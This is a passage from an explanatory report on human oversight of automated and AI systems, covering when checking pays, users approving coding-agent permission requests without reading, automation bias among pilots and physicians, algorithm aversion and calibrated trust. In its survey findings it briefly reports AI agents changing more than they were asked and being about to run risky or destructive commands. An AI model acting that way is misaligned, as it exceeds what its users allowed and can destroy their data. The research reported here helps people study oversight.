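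This weakens the evidence from the engine experiment but does not overturn it. The varying monitor switched between the same two reliability levels as the constant monitors, so both kinds missed about the same number of malfunctions on average. A participant who checked only as often as the average failure rate warranted would have checked both kinds about equally often. Good strategy alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap between 33% and 82%. But people do have one extra reason to check an unpredictable machine, which is to find out how well it is working at the moment.

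### When checking costs more than it saves

Moray and Inagaki's point can be put as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a person who checks it will spot the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays only if

p × d × L > c

Suppose an AI system prepares invoices and 1% of them are wrong. Checking an invoice costs $10 of a clerk's time and has a 60% chance of catching an error if there is one. An undetected error costs $1,000. Each check saves 0.01 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $6 on average, which is less than it costs. The clerk would be right not to check every invoice, and it would be wrong to call this complacency. Checking saves more than it costs only when the error rate exceeds about 1.7%.

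Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer, as this table shows.

| Change to the example | Average saving from a check | Does a $10 check pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 | No |
| The true error rate is 2% | $12 | Yes |
| One error in 100 costs $100,000 | $11.94 | Yes |
| The error rate is 2%, but the clerk's department bears only half the loss | $12 overall, $6 to the department | Yes overall, but not for the department |
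| The clerk sees too little to spot more than 10% of errors | $1 | No |

People can misjudge a system's error rate because they learn about it partly from the errors they notice. Suppose 2% of invoices are wrong and a clerk checks one in ten. Among 200 invoices there will be about four errors, but the clerk has about a two-thirds chance of finding none of them. The clerk may reasonably conclude that the system is nearly perfect and check even less, although checking every invoice would save more money than it costs. The error rate can also rise after a software update, and someone who has stopped checking will be slow to notice.

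The size of the loss is just as easy to misjudge when most errors are small. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $1,000 each and the other one costs $100,000. A clerk who has seen 50 errors has a 60% chance of never having seen an expensive one. Judging from experience, a clerk in that position would put the average cost of an error at $1,000, when the true average is almost twice that.

Someone else may also bear the loss. A developer who approves a command that deletes customers' records loses less than the customers do, perhaps only some time and some reputation. Skipping the check can then make sense for the developer even if it is a bad decision for everyone taken together.

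The rule applies to each output separately, so a person can usually check some outputs and skip others. In the original example, 1,000 invoices contain ten errors. Suppose half of those errors are in the 100 invoices from new suppliers. Checking one of these invoices saves $30 on average, while checking one of the others saves about $3.30. Each check costs $10, so the clerk should check only the new suppliers' invoices. That would cost $1,000 and save $3,000, whereas checking all 1,000 would cost $10,000 and save $6,000.

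### What users of AI agents approve

Permission requests signal when a person should look, whereas the engine monitor gave no signal when it missed a malfunction. Requests should therefore help against complacency, but they only guarantee that the person will respond, and clicking takes far less attention than reading a command.

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, long asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work.

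Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate alone is weak evidence of this. A user who read every request carefully would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because people may reject a plan when they prefer a different approach but have little reason to reject a routine command. A test with planted dangerous commands provides stronger evidence. Anthropic found that testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

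Many users choose not to be asked. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some time switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off. Anthropic published these figures when it announced that a separate AI classifier would review actions by default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. The approval rates therefore describe a way of working that many users have since given up, and the company had a product to promote when it released them.

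An independent survey supports this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

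Developers who carefully reviewed the code that agents wrote were hardly more careful about the actions agents took. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. A command can delete a database or send out a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code would not catch it.

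Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers check more closely. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving more actions without close review, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, so some of the difference may arise because people who think more about security are more candid.

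Approval fatigue is only one reason people click without reading. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants' scrutiny depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the likely consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. Time pressure could mislead an agent in the same way. A user who is late for a meeting might quickly approve twenty commands of the same type without wanting the agent to stop asking about them.

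Some requests are also hardly worth reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. In the rule, *d* is close to zero for such a request, so reading it is nearly worthless even when the possible loss is enormous. Incident reports cannot show how often such requests end well, but they show that telling users to pay more attention would not have been enough.

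### How long people spend looking

Few researchers have measured how long people take to decide on an agent's request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry each approved or denied 18 actions during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. They each spent about 142 seconds deciding, or about eight seconds per action, and blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

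Eight seconds of reading costs about 13 cents for someone who earns $60 an hour. If a careless approval would cost $1,000 and reading gives a 60% chance of preventing it, reading is worth the time even if only one request in 4,500 is dangerous. But this calculation favors reading, because Yan's requests described each action in plain language and participants had nothing else to do. A developer might need several minutes to understand a script, and then more time to recover their train of thought. Not every approval in the experiment was an oversight, either. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have liked the idea.

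For finished code, the evidence comes mostly from pull requests, which are changes that developers submit for review before adding them to a program. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes written by agents were added sooner on average than those written by people, but that changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

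More discussion of a code change does not necessarily mean that people checked it more closely. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on changes by other people. Of the agents' changes that received any recorded review, 58% had comments only from automated tools, and 8% had comments only from people. But developers can read a change without commenting, so these records may undercount human review.

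Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code changes over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue and does not measure how long anyone spent reading the change.

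Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents more would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. But under the cost-of-checking rule, each check is worth less when *p* falls, so a sensible reviewer will inspect less as well as approve more. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on.

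A measure of whether the agents' code improved could separate the two explanations, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had none. They did find that approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, which counts against the idea that the agents were simply getting better. However, experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions, and so received better code.

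### Less monitoring, or a different kind?

Experienced users of Claude Code give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, which may be after one action or a hundred.

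Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The explanation is plausible, and it fits the cost-of-checking rule if experienced users have learned where errors tend to occur.

But more interruptions per turn could still mean less oversight per action. Suppose a new user's turns contain ten actions each and an experienced user's contain thirty. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9%, the new user interrupts once every 200 actions and the experienced user about once every 333. The new user could also refuse each action before it happened, which would not count as an interruption.

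Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's classification, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so the staff may have been right to intervene less.

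Wu and colleagues looked more directly for signs that people compensate for giving an agent more autonomy, and found none. Developers who let agents work more independently tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of all respondents recorded or audited what their agents did. The survey covered different people at one point in time, so it cannot show how anyone's habits change, but it is evidence against the idea that people who delegate more generally watch more closely in some other way.

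Developers do watch the general direction of the work. In the same survey, 57% said they followed the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

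Experienced users therefore probably monitor differently, in a way that works much better for slow errors than for fast ones. An agent that takes the wrong approach to a program may spend ten minutes on it, which gives an attentive user time to notice and redirect it, but a command that deletes the wrong folder can finish in under a second. Anthropic's interruption rates cannot show how many errors of either kind experienced users miss, because they measure how often users stepped in, not how often they should have.

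## Why people accept wrong advice they have looked at

People sometimes read a machine's wrong recommendation and follow it even though the evidence against it is on the same screen. They may be giving the machine too much weight, which is called automation bias, but an observer can see the same behavior in people who ignore the other evidence or don't know enough to interpret it.

### Wrong instructions in a simulated flight

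In the classic experiment on this problem, students in a simulated flight followed 65% of a monitoring aid's wrong instructions (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*).

All but one of the aided students followed at least one of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six, according to Skitka. On average, the students estimated that the aid gave the right instruction 82% of the time (the true figure was 94%), so they had good reason to check the instruments.

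A student who followed a wrong instruction may have seen the gauge and believed the aid over it, or may never have looked at the gauge. Skitka used written scenarios to distinguish between these explanations. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while its gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average choice was 0.01. When the stated reliabilities differed, most students followed the more reliable source.

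Scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor also showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that students in the flight simulation had mostly failed to check the instruments, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw. If so, many commission errors happen because people, like these students, read the advice without checking the evidence that would show it was wrong.

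This is plausible, but choosing between two stated percentages is much easier than deciding while flying with a joystick. People also differed from one another around the average of 0.01. In the aircraft scenario, the students fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

Students in the scenarios also preferred doing something to doing nothing. In the reactor scenario, the computer recommended a shutdown to half the students while the gauges showed no problem, and the other half saw the reverse. Students leaned towards whichever source pointed to a shutdown, by an average of 0.36 towards the computer in the first case and 0.38 towards the gauges in the second. In the flight simulation, the aid always told students to do something, while the instruments often implied that nothing needed doing. The figure of 65% may therefore overstate how readily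 people accept a machine's wrong advice to do nothing.

### Wrong advice compared with missing advice

An aid can also fail by giving no advice at all. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared this failure with wrong advice in a simulated industrial process. Participants diagnosed problems with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave one group wrong advice and another group none. A third group never had an aid.

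Wrong advice and missing advice both made people slower and less accurate, but missing advice reduced accuracy only a little, and wrong advice reduced it much more. Earlier studies had compared the two kinds of error when participants expected one more than the other. Wickens and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at the first failure, which participants had no reason to expect.

People probably accept wrong advice because it seems to answer a question they would have had to answer themselves if they had received no advice. This explanation applies only when people know there is a problem to diagnose. In the flight simulation, students could fail to notice an event if the aid didn't announce it.

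Most of a chat assistant's mistakes are wrong answers, which do more damage than no answer at all, so experiments in which automation simply stops probably underestimate the harm these mistakes do.

### What makes people accept it

Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias. People may want to save effort, or they may anchor on the first answer they see. They may also treat the machine as an authority or feel that it shares responsibility for the result. These causes can all act at once, but some experiments help separate them.

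Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, directly tested the effect of effort. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The experimenters had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.

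Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones, as one would expect if they were saving effort. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions and were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%. This difference in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for the workers' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work of correcting an error therefore had only a small effect. The effort of finding contrary evidence may matter more, since students in the written scenarios were given that evidence and showed no bias towards the computer.

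People sometimes give up a right answer of their own after seeing an AI's wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before they saw an AI's answer. In 48 cases the physician was right and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician gave up the right answer. Anchoring, which means starting from the first answer one sees and adjusting it too little, can't explain this, because the first answer was the physician's own.

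People who treat the machine as an authority would be expected to follow it even when other evidence is just as reliable. The students in the written scenarios did not do so on average, which counts against authority as a general explanation, though it may matter for some people. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of their workers about AI at least a week before the task. Workers who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate, although the more sceptical workers rejected more correct suggestions. First impressions of the system made no difference, as workers whose first three suggestions were all wrong accepted later ones about as often as those whose first three were all right.

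The evidence on shared responsibility is weaker. In the flight simulation, students who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59), as did those who thought it made them more accurate (0.66). But the students answered these questions after the task, so they may simply have been describing what they had done.

In a later experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. On average, they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals. If the two members of a pair had checked independently, each as well as a person working alone, the pair should have followed fewer than two. Each may have relied on the other, which would fit the idea of shared responsibility. But the second student also had a page of multiplication problems to do, and may just have been too busy to check.

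Students whose training explained omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made a reliable difference.

### Some errors are harder to recognise

People also accept wrong advice because they cannot tell that it is wrong. Beck and colleagues planted several types of error, and the share that workers caught varied widely:

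| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A mistake in the digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke one of the task's rules | 31% |

The rules, including one that a figure had to cover the whole company, were at the bottom of every screen, so workers did not have to remember them. But workers could not catch a broken rule just by comparing the suggestion with the table, as they could a wrong digit, because a figure that breaks a rule still matches the table exactly.

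People can misjudge a suggestion without deferring to it. In one case the suggestion was correct, but seeing this required knowing that companies can count the emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% of workers judged it correctly, so most rejected good advice. They seem to have misunderstood the table, and deferring to the supposed AI would have improved their results. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment shows which errors people miss but not how many of those misses the suggestions caused.

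In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make up for this by relying less on a system after seeing it fail. They showed each of 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

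Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept performing as it did in the demonstration, each attempt would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. The value of an attempt therefore fell by 20 cents between one failure and five, but bids fell by only six. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may have worried them more than its record did, but they still seem to have adjusted too little to the additional failures.

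Participants bid about the same amount after failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) as after failures on hard ones (25 cents), and the difference could be chance. This matters because current AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy. Such failures suggest that users can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to predict the next error, yet they made participants no more cautious than other failures did. However, the experiment measured willingness to use the tool, and people who keep using a tool may still check its work more carefully.

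### Doctors given wrong advice on purpose

In medicine, researchers have tested whether specialist knowledge protects people from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted serious mistakes into the other group's. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

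The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The flawed advice also lowered the accuracy of the physicians' first-choice diagnosis by 18.3 points. If the flawed advice had no effect on physicians who never consulted ChatGPT, it lowered reasoning scores among those who did by about 20 points.

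AI-Rx concludes that education does not solve the problem. The trial cannot show this, because every physician had taken the course and might have done even worse without it. The trial also cannot show that the physicians would have done better without AI, because both groups had access to it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that has the same limitation. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

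Part of each gap is the loss of good advice, which would have raised accuracy above what the radiologists could manage alone. But this can hardly explain the whole gap, because inexperienced radiologists working alone would then rate only about one mammogram in five correctly. The wrong suggestions must have misled many of them. Comparing accuracy under wrong advice with baseline accuracy is more useful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below baseline in a simulated study of 223 health professionals.

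The dermatology experiment is the most informative about why doctors accept wrong advice. The AI was a language model that searched medical literature and showed its sources. Physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what they did when only the physician or only the AI was right at first.

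| Physician's view of the sources | AI right: physician switched to the right answer | AI wrong: physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

These physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when the sources did not seem to support it, so they were not deferring blindly. Relying on the sources was also sensible, because when the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians corrected 93 of their own mistakes and gave up 15 right answers.

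Many wrong answers also seemed well supported. Groups of three physicians rated the sources for 192 questions. When most of a group saw support for the AI's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. These rates imply about 24 wrong answers, of which about 11 seemed to have support. Judging answers by their sources thus helped physicians reject about half of the AI's errors but made the rest more convincing.

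The figures for wrong answers rest on only 48 decisions, so they are imprecise. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive sources. A physician who already found an answer persuasive may have read its sources generously, although the instructions were to judge answers and sources separately. An experiment that attached different sources to the same wrong answer would show how much the sources matter.

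### What fluent prose adds

Older decision aids mostly gave a warning, a number or a short instruction. A language model answers in confident, well-organised prose, which might make people trust it more than they should. Researchers have little direct evidence of this, and *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that none of the studies it reviewed tested the idea.

NEJM Clinician describes the physicians in the ChatGPT trial as facing a "fluency trap", but both groups could read fluent advice, and only its accuracy differed. To isolate the effect of fluency, an experimenter would have to give some physicians only the name of a wrong diagnosis and others the same diagnosis in a fluent paragraph.

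Fluent output probably still makes errors harder to recognise, even if it doesn't make people more trusting. Clumsy wording or a misspelt name can be a sign of an error. A language model's writing is just as smooth when its answer is wrong, so the reader has to judge the content without such signs.

Beck and colleagues' catch rates suggest how much the mix of errors could matter. Suppose a system produces 100 figures with wrong digits and 100 that break a rule. Workers would catch about 82 of the wrong digits and 31 of the rule-breaking figures, or 57% of the errors. A better system might produce only ten wrong digits and 90 rule-breaking figures. Workers would then catch about 36% of the errors, even though they were no less careful and no more trusting.

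Language models also give reasons for their answers. If a cockpit aid displays only "engine 1 is on fire", the pilot can check the warning only against other instruments. A chat assistant can explain why a rash is probably rosacea and cite a textbook, and a doctor who finds the explanation convincing may feel that they have checked the answer. But the explanation and the answer come from the same system, so a misreading of the case may affect both.

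Longer answers also take longer to check. A paragraph that makes eight claims may require eight searches, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Longer answers could therefore increase deference even if the prose were not persuasive.

### When people do not defer

Physicians do not always adopt a language model's suggestions. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). GPT-4 alone did well on the same task, so physicians would probably have scored higher if they had deferred to it. In the group's second trial, on patient management, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer.

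Expertise and a personal stake in the result seem to reduce automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the studies reviewed found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that did not find the bias gave specialists tasks that suited their expertise, and other studies of that kind found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants outside these specialist studies had no incentive to review the advice properly.

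Incentives are probably not the whole explanation. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment, although it was only 75 pence. The radiologists were specialists reading mammograms, and wrong suggestions still misled many of them. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

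The availability of other evidence explains more of the pattern. The students in the written scenarios had a second source whose reliability they knew, and they showed no general bias towards the computer. The dermatology physicians usually kept a right answer when they could see that the AI's sources did not support its advice. The radiologists had the image but no gauge or document to settle the right category, so they had to weigh their own reading against the machine's. The most experienced radiologists were better able to do this.

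Other evidence helps only someone who looks at it and can interpret it. The flight students had perfectly reliable gauges but apparently did not check them, and the online workers had the rules on the screen but often failed to apply them. A lawyer who doubts a chatbot's summary of a judgment can check it against the judgment itself, but a client who reads the same judgment may not be able to tell whether the summary is right.

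## Rejecting good automation, and how much to trust

Overseers can also fail by rejecting correct output. This kind of disuse wastes the machine's good work and can also let errors through, because someone who has learned to ignore a system's warnings will ignore the true ones too.

### Alarms that are usually false

Even a fairly accurate alarm produces many false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose a plant has a fault in one hour out of 1,000, and its alarm sounds in 95% of the hours with a fault and 5% of the hours without one. In 1,000 hours the alarm will sound about 51 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false, so an operator who ignores an alarm will be right about 98% of the time.

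Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but it will then miss more faults. Most prefer a low threshold, because missing a fire is worse than evacuating a building for nothing. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...* warns that this choice can backfire if people learn to ignore the alarm, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. A 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods found that an aid may improve on what a person can do alone only if its false alarm rate is fairly low. The best threshold for the alarm and its operator together can therefore differ from the best threshold for the alarm by itself.

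*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) examined whether false alarms affect only how people respond to alarms, and missed faults only how much they trust silence. The group's experiments found that misses reduced only trust in silence, but false alarms reduced both that trust and people's response to alarms. People who have heard too many false alarms may go back to watching the gauges, although silence is still excellent evidence that nothing is wrong. In the example, only about one silent hour in 19,000 contains a fault.

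An AI agent's permission requests can work like false alarms if most of them interrupt harmless commands. Users who learn to click through them are ignoring a warning, and so rely on the agent too much.

### Losing confidence after a visible mistake

Seeing a machine make a mistake can also put people off using it. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues found that students at first considered an automated aid trustworthy, but after watching it err they distrusted even a reliable one. Telling them why the aid might err restored their trust, but it also made them rely more on aids that didn't warrant it.

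Some people reject a machine even when they know it performs better than they do. In an experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues described in their 2001 framework, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second. They saw a computer program's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the program's. Of those who had learned that the program made far fewer mistakes, 81% still chose their own.

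Students in a related experiment saw the program's verdict before they answered, and they were more likely to accept bad verdicts than to reject good ones. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to the timing of the advice, but the choice students faced also differed. Students who saw the verdict first could accept or reject it for each photograph, while the others had to make a single choice between relying on the program and relying on themselves.

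*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested more directly the effect of seeing mistakes. In the first study, 361 people and a statistical model forecast how well business students had done, using the same information from the students' applications. Some participants first saw how accurate the model was on 15 students, some saw their own accuracy, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

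The model beat people in all five studies. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the business students, and 90–97% more when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Participants consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but rarely lost confidence in people after seeing people's larger errors. The pattern also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so pride in their own work cannot fully explain it.

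The same researchers then found that people object less to a model if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 participants forecast pupils' rankings on a mathematics test. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. Those who chose the adjustable model moved its forecasts by less than five points on average. Participants who could adjust the model also forecast more accurately overall, because more of them used it.

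In a further study, the amount of adjustment allowed did not affect how many people accepted the model. Offering a little control is therefore an easy way to reduce disuse. But a company could also make people comfortable with an AI system by adding an "edit" button, without giving them a realistic chance of catching its errors.

Later research does not support the claim that people are generally averse to algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This finding can be reconciled with the forecasting studies, because participants in those studies who had not yet seen the model's results also had more confidence in it than in human forecasts.

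Whether people prefer AI also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found that consumers were averse to AI by only a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and that this varied with the setting. A designer cannot assume that users of a new AI system will start out either too trusting or too suspicious.

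### Calibrated trust

Lee and See give a more precise account of how much people should trust a machine. They define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose by depending on it. Reliance is what the person then does. A pilot might trust the autopilot completely but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

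Trust is well *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse.

*Resolution* is how closely trust follows differences in capability. A person has poor resolution if they trust a translation program that is right 99% of the time only slightly more than one that is right 80% of the time. The people who bid to use a diagram-drawing tool seem to have had poor resolution, since they lowered their bids too little as the tool failed more often.

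*Specificity* is how much a user's trust depends on the particular function and moment. A user with high functional specificity might trust a chat assistant to summarise a contract but not to add up the payments in it. A user with high temporal specificity would check more carefully after a software update.

Trust can be right on average and still be a poor guide to individual answers. Suppose nine in ten of the questions that a legal assistant receives are about domestic law, and it answers 95% of those correctly but only 45% of those about foreign law. It is right 90% of the time overall. A user who expects 90% accuracy on every question has well-calibrated trust in the assistant as a whole, but trusts its answers on foreign law twice as much as their accuracy warrants. An overseer needs to know which answers to doubt, so the specificity of trust (how closely it follows differences in accuracy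 between kinds of question) matters more for catching errors than its overall level.

People may also be slow to act on what they see. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange juice plant and could switch each part between manual and automatic control. The participants rarely switched during a session, even after a failure.

Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trust: the system's record, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. They argue that trust is more fragile when it rests on only one of these. If users know only that a forecasting model has a good record, one bad forecast threatens their only reason for trusting it. If they also know that the model ignores public holidays, they can explain a bad forecast for Christmas week and keep using the model for weeks without holidays.

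A suspicious temperament does not seem to help people much in catching automation's errors. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency noticed 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers noticed 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

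### Why telling people to be sceptical is not enough

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made under uncertainty, explains why general suspicion has limited value. It separates *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from the *criterion*, which is how suspicious an output must look before the person rejects it. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that an overseer flags and *F* the share of right outputs that they flag by mistake. In the standard model,

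sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. It is zero for 50%, positive for larger proportions and negative for smaller ones. The model assumes that right and wrong outputs each vary in how suspicious they look, following normal curves of equal width.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Its overseer flags 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, so the overseer's sensitivity (d′) is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. A manager then tells the overseer to be more sceptical, and the overseer starts flagging 80% of the wrong recommendations. If sensitivity stays the same, the overseer must also flag about 14.5% of the right ones.

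| Overseer | Wrong ones flagged | Right ones flagged | Errors caught | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning (d′ = 1.9) | 60% | 5% | 30 | About 48 |
| More sceptical (d′ = 1.9) | 80% | 14.5% | 40 | About 138 |
| More sensitive (d′ = 2.5) | 80% | 5% | 40 | About 48 |

With the warning, the overseer catches ten more errors but also rejects about 90 more good answers. That is worthwhile only if missing an error is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a good answer, which might be true for drug doses but probably isn't for film recommendations. The overseer can catch more errors without rejecting more good answers only if their sensitivity improves, and that takes something like relevant knowledge or a second source of evidence.

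An overseer may also find it hard to stay sceptical. Before the warning, 39% of the recommendations the overseer rejected were wrong, but afterwards only 22% were. An overseer who keeps hearing that the machine was right may start to dismiss their own doubts.

The two rates together also measure appropriate reliance, which requires a high *H* and a low *F*. An organisation that reports only how many errors its staff catch could improve its figures by telling them to reject more output, whether or not it is correct.

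### Does a person with an AI beat the better of the two?

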